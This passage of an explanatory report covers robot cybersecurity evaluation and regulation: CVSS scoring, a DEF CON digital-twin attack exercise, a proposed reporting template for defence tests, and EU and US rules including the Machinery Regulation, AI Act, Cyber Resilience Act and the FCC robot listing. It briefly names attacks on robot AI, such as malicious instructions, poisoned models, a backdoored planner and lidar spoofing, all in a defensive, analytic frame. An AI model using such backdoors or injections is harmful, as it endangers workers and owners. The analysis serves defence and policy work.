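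CVSS scores also involve judgement. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ICS-CERT as of 03/03/2026* (2026) compares two US bodies' ratings of one flaw, CVE-2025-55705. They agreed on only five of eight inputs. ICS-CERT, which handles flaws in industrial systems, rated the loss of confidentiality and integrity as low, while the standards institute NIST rated both as high.

CVSS and RVSS can help an owner decide which flaw to fix first. Neither measures how well a security framework protects a robot.

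### Simulated exercises

At DEF CON 34 in August 2026, VicOne offered an exercise called the Physical AI Safety Stress Test for up to 80 teams. Each team could attack its own digital twin, or simulated copy, of two robots without endangering anyone. The robots were the Reachy Mini Lite and the LeKiwi, which has wheels and an arm. The tasks covered malicious instructions to the robot's AI, poisoned models, misleading images, cloud services, communication through ROS 2 and DDS, and firmware.

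Such an exercise can train engineers and show them how a software flaw changes a robot's movements. Because every team starts from the same conditions, organisers can also compare results. But the organisers normally build in the weaknesses that teams have to find. If 60 of 80 teams solve a task, this shows how hard that weakness was to exploit, not how secure commercial robots are. To test a defence, the organisers would have to give some teams a protected robot and others an unprotected one, then compare how often each group succeeded.

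VicOne's announcement, published before the event, promotes the company's services and contains no results. The company also offers Radeis, a tool that The Robot Report describes as a safety validator for robots in Nvidia's Isaac Sim simulator. This commercial interest is a reason to ask for the exercise's full results and rules before treating it as evidence about real robots.

### A minimum report for comparing two frameworks

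For a fair comparison, researchers would run both frameworks on the same robot with the same tasks and attacks. The survey recommends that the attacks include harmful requests, instructions hidden in the scene, false sensor signals, corrupted maps or memory, altered commands and false messages from other robots. For each framework, the report should state at least:

- *Attacker*: what the attacker can access, what they know about the defence, and how many attempts they have.
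- *Robot*: its speed, sensors, computer and tasks, and whether the test used simulation or hardware.
- *Attack results*: the number of attempts and successes at each stage, from accepting an instruction to physical harm, with separate figures for known and adaptive attacks.
- *Response*: the typical and longest detection times, the number of undetected attacks, and the distance travelled before containment at normal working speed.
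- *False alarms*: the number per operating hour, the total hours tested, and what the robot does after an alarm.
- *Timing*: the average and longest added delay and the number of missed deadlines, with the robot's AI running on the same computer.
- *Normal work*: task success without an attack, with the framework on and off.
- *Trust*: the components that must be genuine and correct, and any model, sensor or key that the defence shares with the part it checks.
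- *Testers*: who designed and paid for the test, and which attacks they left out.

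## What standards and laws require

Rules on robot security cover different things. A *process standard* covers how a maker works, such as how it tests code and handles reports of flaws. A *product requirement* covers what the robot must do, such as reject unauthorized changes to its safety program. A *market restriction* covers who may sell robots. A maker with an excellent process can still ship a robot with a memory error, and a government can bar a well-protected robot because of where it was built.

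| Rule | Type | Applies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Process and product | Voluntary | Maker, or a certifier it hires |
| ISO 10218 | Mainly product | Voluntary, new edition in 2025 | Maker and integrator |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 (road vehicles) | Process and product | All new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 | Approval authority |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Product | From 20 January 2027 | Usually the maker |
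| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Process and product | Reporting from 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Usually the maker |
| US Covered List entry for robots | Market restriction | Since 28 July 2026 | Federal Communications Commission |

### Standards for makers and integrators

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Part 4-1 covers the development process and requires a maker to identify likely threats, test its code against them, handle reported flaws and deliver security updates. Part 4-2 sets requirements for the components themselves, such as authenticating users and checking the integrity of software. Its four security levels range from protection against casual or accidental misuse at level 1 to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources at level 4. A certificate for part 4-1 alone gives no security level,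 so a buyer who wants one has to ask about part 4-2.

Other parts cover the whole installation. An integrator, the company that builds a robot into a working site, divides the site into zones, sets a target security level for each and controls the traffic between them. The firewall that researchers put in front of a MiR robot's safety controller controls traffic in this way. Part 4-2 also requires components to validate their inputs, but a false distance from a spoofed lidar may pass if it has the right format and a plausible value.

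ISO 10218 covers the safety of industrial robots, with part 1 addressed to makers and part 2 to integrators. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity, but only where an attack could affect safety. The maker has to consider whether someone could interfere with the safety functions. The integrator has to consider this again for the complete installation, because a remote-maintenance link added on site may give attackers a way in that the maker never assessed.

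ISO 10218 defines an industrial robot as an arm that moves in at least three axes. The warehouse robot has no arm, so its maker would use ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks.

Most robot makers can declare conformity themselves, but an authority must approve each type of road vehicle before the carmaker can sell it. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system and to show that they have assessed and reduced the risks for each vehicle type. Its list of threats includes false satellite positioning messages. Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates. If an update fails, the vehicle must restore its earlier software or enter a safe state.

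### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, takes effect on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). It replaces a 2006 directive that did not explicitly address attackers. Two of the regulation's safety requirements directly concern tampering.

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, "Protection against corruption", requires that connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine has to show which safety software it is running and collect evidence of any intervention in it, legitimate or not.

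Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Neither people nor the machine itself, including while it is learning, may change the limits of the safety functions in a way that could create a hazard. A log must record each new version of the safety software, and the entry must be kept for five years after the upload.

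For the warehouse robot, these requirements would cover an intruder who reprograms the safety controller to ignore the laser scanner, but not one who copies camera images, since that puts nobody in physical danger. The text also sets no test or attack success rate, and it leaves the maker to judge which attempts are foreseeable.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err.

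Article 15 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The European Commission must instead write the requirements for high-risk AI, including those of Article 15, into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the change is meant to reorganise the obligations rather than abolish them, but that their real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

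Between January 2027 and August 2028, machine makers have a general duty to protect their machines against malicious interference, but no machinery rule names data poisoning. Once standards written for the AI Act exist, makers can use them to show conformity, even before August 2028. Writing before the Omnibus was adopted, Taylor Wessing (2026) warned that makers still have to assess risks by the current state of science and technology while standards are missing.

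The later requirements may not apply to the warehouse robot's planner. They cover high-risk AI that serves as a safety component or is itself the machine. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. AI meant only for automation or efficiency does not meet the first part of that definition. If a separate controller stops the robot near people, the maker can argue that a planning error endangers nobody. Using a separate controller is good safety design, but this argument would exempt the planner from the rules on poisoned data.

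### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers most products with digital elements, including robots, whether or not an attack could injure anyone. From 11 December 2027, products must be sold without known exploitable vulnerabilities and in a secure default configuration. A robot that ships with ROS 2's security switched off, or with the same root password as every other unit, would be hard to justify under the second requirement.

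The maker must also list the product's software components and provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product's expected period of use is shorter. A robot built to work for ten years may need longer support. Updates are normally free, though a maker and a business customer can agree otherwise for a custom-made product.

The reporting duty started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers products already on the market. If the warehouse robot's maker learns at 9:00 on Monday that criminals are using a flaw in its robots, it must send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, with a final report about a month later. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

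This duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the owner's permission. Laflamme's takeover of G1 robots in a laboratory would not meet that test, although Unitree would still have to repair the flaw. The reports could eventually supply some of the attack figures that public databases lack, if the authorities publish them.

### When the maker may check its own robot

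For most machines, the maker carries out the conformity assessment alone. It compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities can ask for the documentation and order a recall, but they usually act after the sale.

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for a short list of products. The list includes machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. If the warehouse robot relies on a conventional laser scanner and safety controller to detect people, its maker can assess the robot without a notified body. If it relies on a neural network that keeps learning, a notified body has to examine the robot. The wording is unclear on whether this also applies to a network that was trained in the factory and no longer changes.

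Some other machines, such as certain saws and presses, must be assessed by a notified body unless the maker follows *harmonised standards*, which are European standards whose use gives a product a legal presumption of conformity. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly lets makers assess ordinary products themselves but sets stricter procedures for those it lists as important or critical, such as firewalls. Warehouse robots are not on those lists.

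Self-assessment lets small makers sell without waiting months for a certifier. But if a maker overlooks a possible attack, there may be no outside reviewer to catch it.

### The US decision on foreign-produced robots

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment that it may not authorise because national security agencies consider it an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need this authorisation before anyone can import or sell them. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices". Mondaq reproduces the definition, which covers a mobile machine that

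- can move or navigate on the ground
- operates at a distance from a human operator, on commands or sensor data
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station
- has a sensor for its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote commands.

The software, which by definition includes firmware and AI model weights, may run on the robot or elsewhere. Connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, unmanned underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms are excluded. Drones have had their own entry since December 2025. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists autonomous warehouse robots among the products clearly in scope.

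A robot is foreign-produced unless it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65% of its component costs. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. According to Sidley, the threshold rises to 75% in 2029. National Law Review gives 70%, but Sidley cites the procurement regulation.

The decision affects new models. The FCC (2026) confirms in a fact sheet that shops may still import and sell models it has already authorised, that owners may keep using their robots, and that the decision does not affect federal purchases.

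Without an exception, the listing would also have blocked security patches for those older models, because FCC rules no longer allow changes to covered equipment. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore permits software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029. A retrained AI model that removes a backdoor would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether one that only adds new abilities would.

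Consumer Reports points out that owners might stop receiving updates after that date, although the government has extended such deadlines before. A maker that sells the same robot in the EU in December 2027 will normally have to provide updates there until at least December 2032.

The waiver does not cover hardware changes, so a maker that wants to add a separate safety chip to an authorised robot may need individual permission. The law firm Wiley reports in *Covered List Roundup* that the FCC first granted a robot maker such permission in October 2026.

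### Does place of production measure security?

The two main reasons in the government's determination, as quoted by the FCC (2026), are that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the US economy and national security, and that attackers could use the robots' network connections to spy on Americans or take control of the machines. The Hacker News reports that the determination cites three published security findings, including UniPwn, but that the FCC's documents identify no confirmed campaign against robots in use.

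Supporters add that the risk goes beyond individual flaws. Robert Little, a robotics adviser quoted in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), says the administration appears to be concerned about the Chinese government's authority over companies that operate in China. This is the best argument for the measure, because a state that can compel a manufacturer to sign a malicious update doesn't need to find a flaw, and no signature check on the robot would stop the update.

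But the definition doesn't measure that power. According to Sidley, where engineers design a robot doesn't affect whether it counts as foreign-produced. A robot assembled in the United States from mostly American parts could run software that a company abroad writes, signs and updates.

A firmware analyst quoted in IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* accepts that the risks are real and that origin matters, but argues that "security is a property of engineering, not geography" and wants the government to examine the devices. Suppose the warehouse robot's maker assembles two versions in the United States, each with the same software and $20,000 of components. One contains $13,500 of American parts (67.5%) and may be sold. The other has an imported lidar, which reduces the American share to 60%, so it can't get authorisation. An attacker who finds a flaw in the shared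 software can use it against both. In 2029, new models with the first version's mix of parts would also fail the test, without any change to their security.

Makers can apply to the Department of War for a conditional approval, and applications close on 1 January 2028. Applicants must state who supplies the software and its updates, which comes closer to addressing security, and submit a plan to move manufacturing to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* describes the first two approvals, for the Swedish mower maker Husqvarna and for ANSCER, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Both last indefinitely if the companies keep to their manufacturing plans and their products pass updated vetting.

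The measure therefore looks like a mixture of security and industrial policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* describes its force as industrial policy, even though the paper supports it. The measure may reduce the number of robots that a foreign government could control through their makers, but authorisation does not show that a robot resists attack.

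### What the warehouse robot's maker would need

Suppose the maker wants to launch a new model in the EU and the United States in early 2028. It would need:

- a risk assessment that covers attacks as well as faults, with tests showing that an intruder on the main computer can't disable the safety controller
- a list of the safety-critical software, a description of its protection and a working log of changes
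- a software bill of materials, a procedure for handling flaws and a stated support period
- declarations of conformity for the EU
- for the United States, a calculation of domestic component costs or a conditional approval that it applied for before the January deadline.

A certificate for IEC 62443-4-1 would support the evidence on handling flaws, but it wouldn't replace the tests of the robot.

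Suppose a thief uses an undetected backdoor in the planner to have pallets delivered to the wrong loading dock. The robot still meets the safety requirements because it brakes for every worker. The backdoor was not a known vulnerability when the robot went on sale, and the update log correctly shows an approved version. The US definition includes the model's weights, but nobody was required to test them. The maker must send the early warning within 24 hours of learning of the theft and its cause.

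An attacker could also aim a laser at the safety scanner so that the scanner fails to detect a worker. This creates a hazard, so the maker's compliance depends on whether the attack was reasonably foreseeable. Published lidar attacks make that hard to deny, but a maker could argue that nobody could keep a laser on a moving robot in a busy warehouse. If the maker did its own compliance assessment, an authority might not examine that argument until after an accident.
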